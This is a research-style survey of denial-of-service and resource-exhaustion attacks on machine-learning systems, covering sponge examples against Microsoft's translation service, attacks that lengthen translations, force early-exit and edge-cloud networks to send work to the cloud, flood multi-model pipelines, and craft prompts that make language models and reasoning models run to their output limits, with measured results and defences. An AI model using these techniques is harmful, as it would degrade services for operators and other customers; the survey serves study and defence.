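Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, its January 2025 account of that work, the team names denial of AI service once, in a list of the security attacks it considers. It reports no result for such an attack. None of its five case studies concerns availability:

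| System | What the team tested | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Model that reads images and text | Malicious instructions written on an image | Help with illegal activities |
| Language model connected to speech tools | Automated persuasion | Fraud |
| Chatbot | Conversations with a user in distress | Damage to mental health |
| Image generator | Prompts that do not specify a person's gender | Stereotyped pictures |
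| Video-processing application | A crafted file sent to an outdated component | Access to internal resources |

The video application is the most relevant example. It used an old version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program, and a crafted file could make the service send requests to internal systems. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. Such a service is also an obvious place to look for files that take far too long to process, but the team reports nothing about processing time.

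Five case studies are weak evidence of how many of the 80 operations found an availability problem. If 4 of the 80 had found one, a random selection of five would have had a 77 percent chance of including none of them. If 16 had, the chance would have been about 32 percent. The team chose its cases to illustrate lessons, so the absence of an availability problem among them is weaker evidence than these figures suggest. The paper's chart of operations separates safety from security but has no figure for availability.

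The team's testing methods may also contribute. A test that scores only the content will pass a correct answer that took ten times as long as it should have. PyRIT, the team's open-source testing tool, can send prompts automatically and score the outputs. In the image-generator case, the team submitted each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Recording the time and computation for each run would have taken little extra effort.

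### Recent tests by other organisations

Public findings on service availability from other cloud providers and AI laboratories are hard to find. Two prominent reports published in late 2026 measured harmful answers instead. For *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, asked Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini for help planning violent attacks. All four produced usable information after the testers bypassed their safeguards.

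*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results for 1,849 prompts about hacking. The leading open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, gave a prohibited answer 44 percent of the time, compared with less than 16 percent for every closed frontier model. The paper also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure, but such a refusal involves no delay and affects only the user who made the request.

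Their advice to test a model as a coding agent, which writes and runs its own programs, is more relevant to availability. MathGPT failed in a simple version of this setup. A team that already runs such tests could record how many programs never finish and how much processor time they use.

The two tests had other purposes, so they are not evidence that the same models resist slowdowns. They are also only two examples from a large body of work, and other laboratories may have published lesser-known availability tests.

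### Why the shortage of findings is weak evidence

ATLAS is selective. Trend Micro, a security company that contributed a case in 2025, noted that MITRE had accepted only 31 cases since 2020. The total had more than doubled by July 2026, but many of the additions concern prompt injection against assistants and agents. The number of cases for each kind of attack depends on what contributors choose to study as well as on how often the attack occurs. MITRE's material for defenders is also thin on denial of service. The *Denial of AI Service* page in D3FEND, its separate catalogue of defences, lists no artifacts, which are the files, processes or other digital objects that would connect the technique to particular defences.

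Availability is also hard to test responsibly. MITRE advises red teams to agree on resource limits and stop conditions in advance, so a careful team may stop before the service overloads. It also recommends isolated environments for destructive tests. These have no other customers, so the team has to simulate their traffic to measure how much an attack would delay them. In many companies, the engineers who test capacity probably work separately from the red team, and their results may never appear in a red-team report.

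The shortage is, however, slight evidence against the idea that crafted inputs often bring down large AI services. Customers notice outages, unlike data theft, which can stay hidden for months. If such attacks were common, at least one of the 18 incidents in ATLAS would probably involve one, and none does. The evidence is weak because customers rarely learn what caused an outage, and the operator may not know the cause or may prefer not to publish it. It is even weaker for moderate slowdowns, which customers could easily mistake for the effect of ordinary heavy traffic.

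## Sponge examples and the test on Microsoft's translation service

Microsoft published no measurements from its exercise on Azure, but outside researchers have published some for its public translation service. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) introduced inputs of that name, which take an unusual amount of computation to process. As far as they knew, theirs was the first denial-of-service attack on the machine-learning components of a system. They tested it on language and image models running on their own hardware, then on Microsoft's service, where the response time rose from about 1 millisecond to about 6 seconds.

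The team, mostly from the University of Cambridge, started from the fact that two inputs of the same size can require very different amounts of computation from a network. Hardware designers had concentrated on average performance, so the team looked for the worst case. They kept text length and image dimensions fixed, so a sponge example could not require more computation merely by being bigger.

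### More tokens, fewer zeros

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, while an unfamiliar string breaks into several. In an example from the paper, the 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia" becomes 4 tokens, but it becomes 7 if someone mistypes one letter. In the extreme case, every character becomes a separate token.

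A sponge example can also make the output longer. A translation model first encodes the whole input, then runs its decoder, the part that writes the translation, once for each output token. Each run uses the encoded input and the text written so far. The work therefore depends on the product of the numbers of input and output tokens, so doubling both can roughly quadruple it.

Another way to make the hardware do more work is to reduce activation sparsity, the share of zeros among a network's intermediate values. Many networks, especially those for images, pass these values through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying by zero gives zero, so some specialised chips skip those multiplications and avoid moving the zeros to and from memory. An input that produces fewer zeros reduces these savings.

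The two effects enter the paper's formula for energy at different points:

E = (P_static + P_dynamic) × t

Static power is what a chip draws when idle, dynamic power rises with the amount of circuitry in use, and t is the running time. Longer inputs and outputs mainly increase t. Fewer zeros mean more activity on the chip, which increases dynamic power and may also increase t.

### Searching with gradients or by evolution

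For images, Shumailov and colleagues used white-box access to adjust each pixel in the direction that made the network's intermediate values larger. This gradient method is harder to use on text because nobody can change a letter by a tiny amount.

They used a genetic algorithm, which imitates evolution, for text and as an alternative for images. The program begins with random inputs and measures how much energy or time the model takes to process each one. It keeps the inputs that take the most, combines parts of them, makes some random changes and measures again. Over many rounds, the inputs take more energy or time to process.

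The genetic algorithm needs only one number for each input, which can be an estimate of the number of operations or a measurement of energy use or response time. In the experiments, response time was a noisier measure than energy because processors change speed as they heat up and cool down.

### Results on language models

The team compared sponge examples with ordinary text and with random strings of the same length. The results below are for the longest inputs tested on each task. They come from white-box searches and show resource use on a graphics processor as a multiple of that for ordinary text.

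| Task | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge example | Time, sponge example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 13.5 | 26.6 | 20.6 |
| English to French | 2.7 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| English to German, 2016 model | 1.6 | 27.8 | 24.2 |
| English to German, 2018 model | 1.4 | 30.8 | 26.5 |
| English to Russian | 2.8 | 26.4 | 22.9 |

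The paper's abstract puts the increase at "a factor of 30×" and calls it frequent. That fairly describes the results for three of the four translation models, but not for English to French or the grammar task. The grammar task outputs a single label, so a sponge example can't make the output longer. The pronoun task also has a short answer but still showed a large increase, so output length can't explain every large increase.

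On the pronoun task, random strings caused half the energy increase that sponge examples did, without any search. An attacker could therefore cause some extra work just by sending gibberish, though gibberish would be easier to recognise than a normal sentence. On three of the translation models, random text was far less effective than sponge examples, probably because it did not reliably make the models produce long outputs.

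Sponge examples transferred poorly between models. In a separate experiment, examples optimised for one English-to-German model took that model 43 times as long to process as ordinary text on a graphics processor. On three other translation models, the transferred inputs took only 1.6 to 3.3 times as long. An attacker who can neither see the target model nor time its responses would lose most of the slowdown.

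### The test on Azure

In the test of the translation service, the team had only a customer's access and knew nothing about the model or its hardware. Their server, on the same continent as Azure's, sent texts of exactly 50 characters and timed each response. The genetic algorithm used these times to choose the next texts.

The team ran four searches in sequence, waiting for each text to finish before sending the next. All four found inputs that took far longer than ordinary text, and the slowest took about 6 seconds. The processing times Azure reported also rose, so network delay was not the cause. Some translations ran to thousands of characters.

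Shumailov and colleagues made about 200,000 queries in their experiments, all paid for and correctly formed. They worked at night in the data centre's time zone and used 50-character inputs, although the service accepted up to 10,000 characters. They notified Microsoft, shared a draft of the paper, and worked with the company to add sponge examples to the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which also contained the red-team exercise.

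The paper reports a 6,000-fold increase, but this figure depends heavily on the baseline of 1 millisecond. That baseline is surprisingly low, because an ordinary input took about 56 milliseconds on one of the team's own translation models, running on a graphics processor. Microsoft may have had a much faster system. It may also have answered some ordinary requests from a cache of earlier results, without running the model again. Later papers such as *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) repeat the 1-millisecond baseline without a new measurement.

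With a baseline of 56 milliseconds, a 6-second response would take about 107 times as long, which would still be a serious slowdown. In *Availability Attacks against Neural Networks*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted an early summary in which the researchers reported slowing language systems "over 100 times". The absolute time of 6 seconds for a 50-character text is more useful than the factor of 6,000.

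The team suspected that Azure had a cache because texts that had been slow in one round often caused little delay in the next. If so, an attacker couldn't keep slowing the service by replaying the same text, the way the red team replayed its prepared requests in the other Azure exercise. The genetic algorithm still found slow inputs because it kept producing new ones. But this search, unlike the red team's, took place on the live service and could have shown up in its logs.

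The test did not measure any delay to other customers. The team had only one request in progress at a time, so it could occupy only one processing slot, however long each request took. Suppose a service can process 100 translations at once. To keep all 100 slots busy, an attacker would need to send about 17 requests per second if each took six seconds, or nearly 1,800 per second if each took 56 milliseconds. Slow inputs would therefore require far less traffic, but the attacker would still have to send many of them, and automatic scaling or a limit on each account could hinder the attack.

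### A cut-off for expensive requests

Shumailov and colleagues proposed that, before deploying a model, operators measure the time or energy that ordinary inputs need and then set a limit for each request. The service would stop any request that exceeded the limit and return an error. If ordinary translations took at most 0.2 seconds and the limit were 0.5 seconds, the service would stop a sponge example that would have run for 6 seconds after a twelfth of that time. An attacker could still send requests that stay just below the limit, so this defence reduces the damage each request can do but doesn't prevent the attack.

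This approach requires designers to plan for the worst case as well as the average. An error message may be acceptable from a translation service, but not from a moving car's vision system. For systems that must respond in time, the paper recommends designing for worst-case performance and, where necessary, providing a fallback, such as stopping the car.

### How one letter can delay the end of a translation

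Sponge examples found by a genetic algorithm can look like nonsense. In *NMTSloth* (2022), Chen, Song and colleagues showed that a normal sentence with a small change can also work as a sponge example. A translation model stops when it produces an end-of-sentence token or reaches a maximum length set by the developer. Their program, also called NMTSloth, searches for changes that make the end-of-sentence token less likely, so that the model continues towards the maximum.

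The program needs white-box access because it uses gradients to find the part of the sentence that most affects when the model stops. It then tries small changes there, such as adding a letter or replacing a word, and keeps the version that produces the longest output. In one example, adding a letter to a German sentence increased the computing time from 0.876 to 20.382 seconds, a factor of about 23.

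Chen and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 sentences for each of three public translation models. The most effective type of change, made once per sentence, raised the average processing time on a CPU by 86 percent for AllenAI's model, 352 percent for Google's T5 and 3,154 percent for Helsinki-NLP's model. They also tested four existing methods designed to find mistranslations, and none raised the average time by more than 20 percent with one change. This suggests that inputs designed to cause wrong translations do not usually cause slow ones.

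Part of the difference between the models comes from the maximum output length, which was 512 tokens for Helsinki-NLP and 200 for the other two. If a normal translation has 20 tokens, an attack can multiply the number of decoding steps by at most 10 with a maximum of 200, and by about 26 with a maximum of 512. Gu and colleagues point out that when an attack reaches the maximum, the reported increase depends largely on how the operator has configured the service.

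Chen and colleagues examined 1,455 translation models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and found that 1,370 had a maximum output length of 500 to 600 tokens. They attribute these high limits to developers wanting to stop endless loops without cutting off real translations. None of the configuration files they collected set a time limit.

Typical translations are much shorter. In a collection of United Nations documents, half of the Chinese-to-Russian translations had a length of 42 or less, and 90 percent had a length of 90 or less. Chen and colleagues argue that a low maximum is impractical, since a limit of 42 would cut off about half of these translations. A more moderate limit may still be practical, since the longest translation in the five language pairs they tabulate had a length of 180, and a limit of 200 would have been enough for all of them. But other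 kinds of text may need more, and even with a limit of 200, T5 took about four and a half times as long under attack.

NMTSloth also makes it practical to craft inputs offline. With one change per sentence, it took less than 20 seconds on average to produce an input, and it sent nothing to a live service. Anyone can download these models, so if a company offers one unmodified, an attacker can get an exact copy. *LLMEffiChecker* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to large language models.

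As a defence, Chen and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise the altered sentences from the encoder's output, before the resource-intensive decoding begins. It was at least 87 percent accurate in every test and nearly perfect in most, and it added less than 1 percent to the resources used by an ordinary translation. However, NMTSloth produced the altered sentences for both training and testing. An attacker who knew about the classifier could look for inputs that both evade it and delay the end of the translation, but the study did not test this.

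### Why image classifiers hardly slowed down

Sponge examples had little effect on image classifiers, which perform the same operations on every picture of a given size. Software usually crops or scales pictures to a standard size first, so an attacker is left mainly with activation sparsity as a target. On seven classifiers, Shumailov and colleagues increased energy use by only 1 to 3 percent compared with ordinary photographs, even on a simulated chip that skips zeros. *The SkipSponge Attack* (te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek, 2024) also found an increase of no more than about 3 percent.

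This route had a limited effect in the simulation. When processing ordinary photographs with ResNet-18, a small image classifier, the zero-skipping chip used 87.1 percent of the energy of a chip without that feature. An attacker can at most remove the saving, which would raise energy use by about 15 percent (1 / 0.871 = 1.148). The best sponge examples raised the figure to 89.9 percent, an increase of about 3 percent. DenseNet-161 had the largest saving of the seven networks, with the zero-skipping chip using 71.1 percent of the energy. Removing all of that saving would raise energy use by about 41 percent, but the sponge examples raised it by only about 2 percent.

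An attacker doesn't even need to optimise the pictures. Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, noticed that the earlier sponge images had large areas of nearly uniform colour. They generated almost plain images directly, with only slight random variation between pixels, and compared the share of intermediate values that were not zero after ReLU:

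| Network | Ordinary photographs | Genetic algorithm | Gradient method | Nearly uniform images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 59.2% | 66.8% | 67.2% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.7% | 59.3% | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 62.1% | 67.2% | 65.1% | 68.4% |
| DenseNet-201 | 47.8% | 55.1% | 55.6% | 53.0% |

The plain images gave the highest share on three of the seven networks and came within half a percentage point of the best optimised images on three others. They were clearly worse only on DenseNet-201. Each optimised image took 23 to 136 minutes to produce, while the plain ones took almost no time.

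The first layers of these networks apply filters that respond to features such as edges. A plain area contains few features, so the filters return values close to zero. Batch normalisation then rescales and shifts these values. In the networks that Müller and Quiring studied, it more often shifts a value of zero to slightly above zero than below it, and ReLU keeps everything above zero.

Suppose that normalisation simply adds 0.2. If a plain image produces values between −0.1 and 0.1, they all become positive, and ReLU leaves them unchanged. If a detailed image produces values spread evenly between −3 and 3, about 47 percent are still negative after the shift, and ReLU sets them to zero. Detailed images therefore give the chip more zeros to skip. Random noise increased the energy needed to process text, but in the simulations by Shumailov and colleagues, images of random noise took slightly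 less energy than ordinary photographs.

Some ordinary photographs work almost as well as the artificial images. Müller and Quiring ran a large collection of photographs through each network and selected the 100 that produced the fewest zeros. On ResNet-18, these outperformed both optimisation methods. A picture with a lot of sky or open water could have the same effect by chance, so a filter that blocked such images would also reject legitimate customers. The study measured the share of non-zero values, not the energy or time that a real service would use.

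On the graphics processors that most cloud services use, the zeros make even less difference. According to Gu and colleagues, the standard programs for these processors generally do not skip arbitrary zeros. The hardware is fast because it performs the same operation on large blocks of numbers at once, and checking for scattered zeros could take more time than it saves. Multiplying by zero therefore takes as long as any other multiplication, so a sponge image cannot slow the computation by reducing the number of zeros.

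Some graphics processors can run faster when zeros fall in a fixed pattern. Nvidia's A100, for example, can speed up a calculation if two of every four weights, the network's learned parameters, are zero. Developers can arrange the weights in advance, and they stay the same for every picture. An attacker's image changes only the intermediate values. When Shumailov and colleagues tried to measure the effect of sponge images on a graphics processor, its energy readings normally varied by more than 15 percent, far more than the difference they were looking for.

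Activation sparsity matters more on hardware that exploits it, including some phone processors and chips for spiking neural networks, whose artificial neurons use energy mainly when they fire. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, by Gu and colleagues, reports an attack that increased the number of operations in such networks by 1.5 to 2.6 times, but they estimated the energy use rather than measuring it on a chip.

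An attacker who can interfere with training can also make a network produce fewer zeros for every input. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) did this in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* by manipulating part of the training process, and Gu and colleagues put the resulting increase in energy use at up to 57 percent on a simulated chip. Customers' pictures can then be normal, so checking inputs would not reveal the attack. On a graphics processor that doesn't skip zeros, the altered network would use almost no extra energy.

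## Images that send too much work to the cloud

Sponge images barely slow an ordinary image classifier. However, many services save money by doing less work on easy inputs, which they identify by a model's confidence. An attacker who lowers that confidence can cancel the saving. As in the Azure exercise, the input misleads a model that routes work.

### Networks that stop early on easy pictures

An early-exit network has small classifiers at several depths and stops at the first one that is confident enough. A typical photograph of a dog might stop at the first classifier, while an unusual one passes through every layer. Developers can also split such a network, running the first part on a phone or sensor and the rest in the cloud, so that only uncertain pictures need cloud processing.

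Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) introduced DeepSloth, an attack on these networks, in *A Panda?*. They first tried existing evasion attacks, which caused little delay and often made the networks faster. One attack reduced a network's accuracy from 89 to 10 percent but raised its early-exit score from 0.77 to 0.85, where 1 means that nearly all pictures exit very early and 0 means that none do. The attack had made the early classifiers confident in wrong answers, and the network stops computing once a classifier is confident, whether or not its answer is right.

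DeepSloth minimizes the early classifiers' confidence by pushing them to give every label the same probability. With white-box access, it cut the same network's score from 0.77 to 0.01, so almost every picture went through all the layers. Accuracy fell to 13 percent, but a modified version of the attack kept it at 81 percent with a score of 0.02.

The team also split a network between a device and the cloud. The device normally forwarded 5 percent of the images in an easy test set and 67 percent in a harder one. Under attack, these shares rose to 96 and 99.97 percent. The average delay rose to about 11 milliseconds for both sets, from 0.5 for the easy one and 7.4 for the harder one. The team reports this as an amplification of 1.5 to 5 times, but Gu and colleagues note in their survey that this figure compares the added delay with the 2 milliseconds the attacker spent on each image. Compared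 with the normal delay, the delay under attack was about 22 times as long for the easy set and 1.5 times as long for the harder one.

These delays are estimates. Hong and colleagues put the round trip to a nearby Amazon server at about 11 milliseconds, and their average delays match that time multiplied by the share of pictures forwarded. The calculation uses the same time for each forwarded picture, however many arrive at once, but on a shared service the pictures would have to queue.

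### How a small change sends a picture to the cloud

Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) added the queue in *GateDrain*. They attacked EdgeBoost, a public system with two separate image classifiers. The small one runs on a device and takes 1.3 milliseconds per picture, and the large one runs on a cloud accelerator and takes 27.4 milliseconds. On 8,000 test pictures, the small model alone was right 74 percent of the time and the large one 91 percent. Together they were right 90 percent of the time, although the device forwarded only 46 percent of the pictures to the cloud.

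EdgeBoost first calibrates the small model's probabilities, scaling them to better match how often the model is right. It then computes a confidence margin by subtracting the probability of the model's second choice from that of its top label. If the margin is below 0.72, the device forwards the picture to the cloud.

Suppose the small model gives "otter" a probability of 0.84 and "seal" 0.06. The margin between them is 0.78, so the device answers by itself. If a slight change to the picture shifts the probabilities to 0.74 and 0.14, the margin falls to 0.60. This is below the threshold, so the device sends the picture to the cloud, even though "otter" is still far ahead. Sending a picture to the cloud can therefore take a smaller shift in the probabilities than changing the model's answer.

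With white-box access to the small model, the attackers calculated which changes would shrink the margin, altering no colour value by more than about 3 percent of its range. The share of pictures forwarded rose from 46.3 to 99.9 percent, so an attacked request caused 2.16 times as much cloud work on average. A much fainter change, one step on the 0 to 255 colour scale of an ordinary image file, was still enough to send practically every picture to the cloud. Random changes of half a step had almost no effect, although calculated changes of that size worked.

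The attack also reduced the small model's accuracy from 73 to 29 percent. Few people would see its answers, because the cloud model now handled nearly every picture. A separately trained copy of the cloud model was right on 82.4 percent of the altered pictures, compared with 90.6 percent of the originals.

### Offline and query-based versions

Gu and colleagues tested attackers with different levels of access. In the first three rows below, the attacker prepares everything offline:

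| Attacker's method | Share forwarded | Cloud work per attacked request |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, separate changes for each picture | 99.9% | 2.16× |
| Proxy model, separate changes for each picture | 69.4% | 1.50× |
| One fixed pattern added to every picture | 78.8% | 1.72× |
| Trial and error, seeing only whether a picture was forwarded | 88.5% | 1.91× |

White-box access is more plausible here than for a model that never leaves a data centre, because the small model sits on the customer's device, where an attacker may be able to extract it. The fixed pattern most resembles the Azure exercise, because the attacker does the work once and reuses the result.

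The trial-and-error attacker tries up to 30 random variations of a picture and stops when the device forwards one. This needs no knowledge of the model, but the attacker has to find out whether the device or the cloud handled each picture. The team argues that response times would reveal this, because the cloud model takes about 20 times as long as the small one. They did not build this timing test, and variable network delays could blur the difference. If the test works, the search would be hard for the cloud operator to notice, because the device answers every failed attempt locally and only the successful picture reaches the cloud.

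DeepSloth was also weaker without full access. A fixed pattern lowered the early-exit score of the network described above only from 0.77 to 0.62. Pictures crafted on a proxy with a different design lowered it to 0.63. When the two networks swapped roles, the score fell only from 0.89 to 0.87. Query-based attacks can do better on some networks. The survey by Gu and colleagues describes EREBA, which learns to predict a network's energy use from observations and then searches for inputs that it predicts will use a lot. EREBA raised energy use by up to 2,000 percent.

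An attacker who can choose the pictures doesn't need to alter them. EdgeBoost forwards 46 percent of ordinary pictures to the cloud, so an attacker who knows which ones can send those. Even without that knowledge, a random set of eight contains at least one such picture 99 percent of the time. Altering pictures matters mainly when the attacker can't choose the scene, for example after tampering with someone else's camera feed. Training the small model to resist altered pictures would therefore not stop an attacker who sends ordinary ones.

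### Why doubled demand can multiply waiting times

If all requests take the same time S, the queue formula from the first section becomes

W = S × ρ / (2(1 − ρ))

where W is the mean wait and ρ is the load. Suppose that the load is 0.45 and that all the traffic then becomes attack traffic, which multiplies the load by 2.16 and brings it to 0.972. The top of the fraction grows 2.16-fold, while the spare capacity, 1 − ρ, shrinks from 0.55 to 0.028, about a twentieth of what it was. Together these raise the mean wait about 42-fold. With 27.4 milliseconds per request, it goes from 11 milliseconds to nearly half a second. On a service that starts with a load of 0.2, the same attack brings the load only to 0.43 and roughly triples a very short wait.

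The main case study in *GateDrain* is less extreme because only half of the clients attack. Fifty clients each submit one picture per second, and a single accelerator can process 36.5 per second. Normally the devices forward 23 pictures per second, which is a load of 0.63. When 25 clients submit altered pictures, the devices forward 36.5 per second and the load reaches 1.00. Total cloud demand grows by only 59 percent, and no client submits more pictures than before, but the P99 latency of the other clients' forwarded requests rises 10.46-fold, from 166 to 1,737 milliseconds.

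That factor depends heavily on the simulation's settings. The simulated queue holds at most 64 requests and rejects any beyond that. Processing 64 requests takes about 1.75 seconds, which is where the P99 latency levels off. The increase was about 5-fold with the limit halved to 32 and about 20-fold with it doubled to 128.

Latency without an attack matters just as much. Across four arrival patterns, P99 latency under attack was always between 1.6 and 1.8 seconds, but the increase ranged from 2.26-fold to 12.8-fold because the starting latency differed. It was 757 milliseconds when all clients sent their pictures at the same moment and 133 milliseconds when they sent them at regular but staggered times. Spare capacity provided good protection. With 30 requests per second in total instead of 50, the increase was only 1.6-fold. At 60 per second, the service rejected about 16 percent of the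 ordinary clients' forwarded pictures, which the latency of accepted requests does not reflect.

The team measured processing times on a small Nvidia Jetson computer and an A100 accelerator, then used those times to simulate the queue. The simulation left out network delay, batching and automatic scaling. Batching and scaling would probably reduce the effect in a commercial service, at least until the operator reached a budget limit or ran out of accelerators.

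### Limiting what the cloud accepts

Gu and colleagues tested 12 ways of cleaning up pictures before the small model sees them, such as stronger compression. When the attacker did not expect the cleaning, the best method lowered the share of attack pictures forwarded to the cloud to 85.6 percent. When the attacker planned for it, the share returned to at least 99.8 percent. The strongest methods also made the small model less certain about ordinary pictures, so the device forwarded up to 7.5 percentage points more of them.

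The team then simulated limits on the requests that the cloud accepts. When a limit rejects a picture, the device returns the small model's answer, which is quick but less reliable. The results below come from a test in which 25 attackers spread their traffic over 250 accounts:

| Policy | P99, logged-in clients | P99, all ordinary clients |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms |
| Limit for each account | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms |
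| Priority for logged-in clients | 77 ms | 5,262 ms |
| Account limits, priority, reserved capacity and a shared limit for everyone else | 72 ms | 85 ms |

Limits for each account did almost nothing because every account stayed below its allowance. Giving logged-in clients priority protected them by moving the delay to everyone else. Combining all the measures reduced the delay for both groups, but it rejected 52 percent of the legitimate pictures that devices forwarded for clients who weren't logged in, and it lowered the estimated accuracy for all ordinary clients from 89.7 to 85.5 percent. In a similar simulation, the shared limit alone did nearly as well on latency and rejected about as many pictures, so it caused most of the benefit and most of the harm.

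### Pipelines in which one model creates work for the next

EdgeBoost can send each picture to the cloud model at most once, but in a pipeline a single picture can produce hundreds of jobs. A traffic-monitoring system, for example, might begin with a detector that finds objects in each frame, then pass every object labelled "person" to a face recogniser and every "car" to a licence-plate reader. The amount of computation a frame needs depends on how many objects the detector reports and which model each one goes to.

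*AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that estimates on which route through the pipeline an attacker could create the most work, then alters the picture so that the detector reports many objects that take that route. In one wildlife-monitoring pipeline, only animals labelled "elephant" reached the computationally intensive second classifier. The detector reported 0.06 elephants on average in ordinary pictures and 1,277 in altered ones.

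The team built five pipelines and tested them on their own machines. Besides white-box tests, they ran grey-box tests, in which the attacker knew the pipeline's structure but had to craft the pictures on a proxy detector and transfer them to two others. The table shows the time for an ordinary picture and the increases under attack:

| Pipeline | Ordinary time | Computation, white-box | Time, white-box | Time, grey-box |
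|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic monitoring | 0.045 s | 329× | 303× | 4.6–11.7× |
| Wildlife monitoring | 0.021 s | 2,028× | 419× | 3.5–19.3× |
| Smart-home alerts | 5.7 s | 870× | 2.0× | 0.9–1.3× |
| Expressway surveillance | 0.022 s | 2,408× | 263× | 9.5–17.0× |
| Missing-child alerts | 5.0 s | 622× | 4.9× | about 0.8× |

In the grey-box tests, computation rose by 3.6 to 58.3 times. The extra work has little effect on the total delay in the smart-home and missing-child pipelines, because it comes before a final large language model that takes most of the normal time and receives only a short summary. Their operators might notice the attack through a higher computing bill before any customer complained.

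Choosing the route made a large difference, since existing attacks that only overload the detector increased computation at most 117-fold. However, the route with the most computation is not always the slowest. In a test on the traffic pipeline, false cars raised computation 983-fold and time 87-fold, while false people raised computation 336-fold and time 305-fold. Reading a plate takes far more computation than recognising a face, but the accelerator handles a few large jobs more efficiently than many small ones. The traffic figures in the table above match the test with false people.

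The models in these five pipelines had untrained or only partly trained weights, so the results are better evidence of the resources each route uses than of how a finished product would behave.

### Lost speed or lost detections

Li and colleagues also built a more realistic version of the traffic pipeline, with fully trained models and some common protections. This version processed ten ordinary pictures in 17 seconds but took half an hour to process ten altered ones.

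| Test | Pictures per second | Plate-reading jobs completed | Detections dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 0.578 | 6 | none |
| Attack, no protection | 0.006 | 9,315 | none |
| Attack, stricter detector and batching | 0.018 | 5,576 | none |
| Attack, batching and limited buffers | 0.354 | 304 | 96.7% |

Raising the detector's confidence threshold removed 40 percent of the jobs, but the attack had produced thousands of false objects with high confidence. Limited buffers, which discard new items when full, restored much of the speed to a pipeline that had nearly stopped, but only by dropping 96.7 percent of the detections.

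The test does not establish the paper's warning that such a system would fail to record about 96 percent of passing vehicles, because it used only altered pictures and nearly all the dropped detections were false. A full buffer drops real and false detections alike, so a system receiving both would lose some real cars too. How many would depend on how often real cars arrive while the buffer is full.

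Li and colleagues tested mixed traffic without limited buffers. A single altered picture among 100 cut the speed from 0.66 to 0.32 pictures per second, so it took longer to process than the other 99 together. Batching and the stricter detector raised the speed to 0.69, even though the plate reader still did about 13 times its normal work. With ten altered pictures among 100, the speed was only 0.11 with the same protections, so ordinary engineering can handle an occasional attack picture but not a steady supply.

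### The same decision in language-model services

Some language-model services also try a small model first and use a larger one when necessary. *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) attacked such cascades by adding text to the end of a question. The text both misled the small model and influenced the component that judges whether its answer is good enough. The attack raised token use by up to 149 percent and running time by up to 109 percent. These increases are much smaller than those in *AESOP*, because a question can be passed to a larger model only a few times, but the *GateDrain* simulation showed that doubled demand can be enough to disrupt a busy service.

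Other services use a router, which picks a model before any model answers. Sun and colleagues mention the router in Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which reportedly cuts costs by up to 60 percent. *RerouteGuard* (2026) reports tests in which attackers with partial knowledge got two types of router to send questions to the expensive model close to 90 percent of the time, which improved the answers.

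## Prompts and documents that make language models run to their limits

Routers and cascades determine which model answers a question. Once a language model starts answering, the amount of work depends mainly on when it stops, which the input can also influence. Attackers can search for prompts that keep a model writing for thousands of tokens, or plant extra work in a document that the model reads for someone else. Reported increases vary widely, from less than 2-fold to 658-fold, partly because studies used very different output limits and ordinary prompts for comparison.

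### How a language model's answer ends

At each decode step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one, usually with some randomness controlled by a setting called temperature. As in translation models, generation stops when the software picks the end-of-sequence token or when the answer reaches the operator's output limit. It also stops when the prompt and answer together fill the context window, the longest text the model can handle.

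Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. They try steps, check them and go back when they find a mistake, so harder problems usually take more tokens. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh et al., 2025) notes that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not show these reasoning tokens to users. A two-sentence answer may therefore follow 10,000 hidden tokens, each of which takes a decode step just as a visible token does.

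The cost of a request is roughly proportional to its total number of tokens. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, write this as

C ≈ κ(L_in + L_reasoning + L_answer)

where κ is the cost per token and the three lengths are those of the prompt, the hidden reasoning and the visible answer. Very long answers cost more than the formula suggests, because the model relates each new token to all the earlier ones, an operation called attention. With a prompt of p tokens and n generated tokens, this takes about np + n²/2 comparisons. If the prompt has 100 tokens and the answer grows from 400 to 16,000, the comparisons increase about 1,080-fold, while the rest of the work increases 40-fold. At moderate lengths attention is only a small part of the total. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble On*, found that computation grew almost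 in proportion to length on two small models.

As with translation models, the output limit caps how much an attack can lengthen an answer. A 400-token answer can grow at most 40-fold under a 16,000-token limit and 10-fold under a 4,000-token limit. An attack that always reaches the limit therefore has a reported lengthening factor four times as high under the larger limit.

### ThinkTrap's search through a public interface

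*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an ordinary customer could find such prompts. The attacker has black-box access through an API and sees only the text and length of each reply. The service may limit prompt size and restrict each account to about ten requests per minute. The attacker pays for the tokens used in the search, so wants to find a good prompt quickly.

The search resembles the genetic algorithm that Shumailov and colleagues used on Microsoft's translation service, except that it measures reply length instead of response time. The program represents each prompt as a list of numbers and moves the numbers towards those that produced the longest replies. It then uses a public model's vocabulary to convert them back into text, which does not have to make sense to a person.

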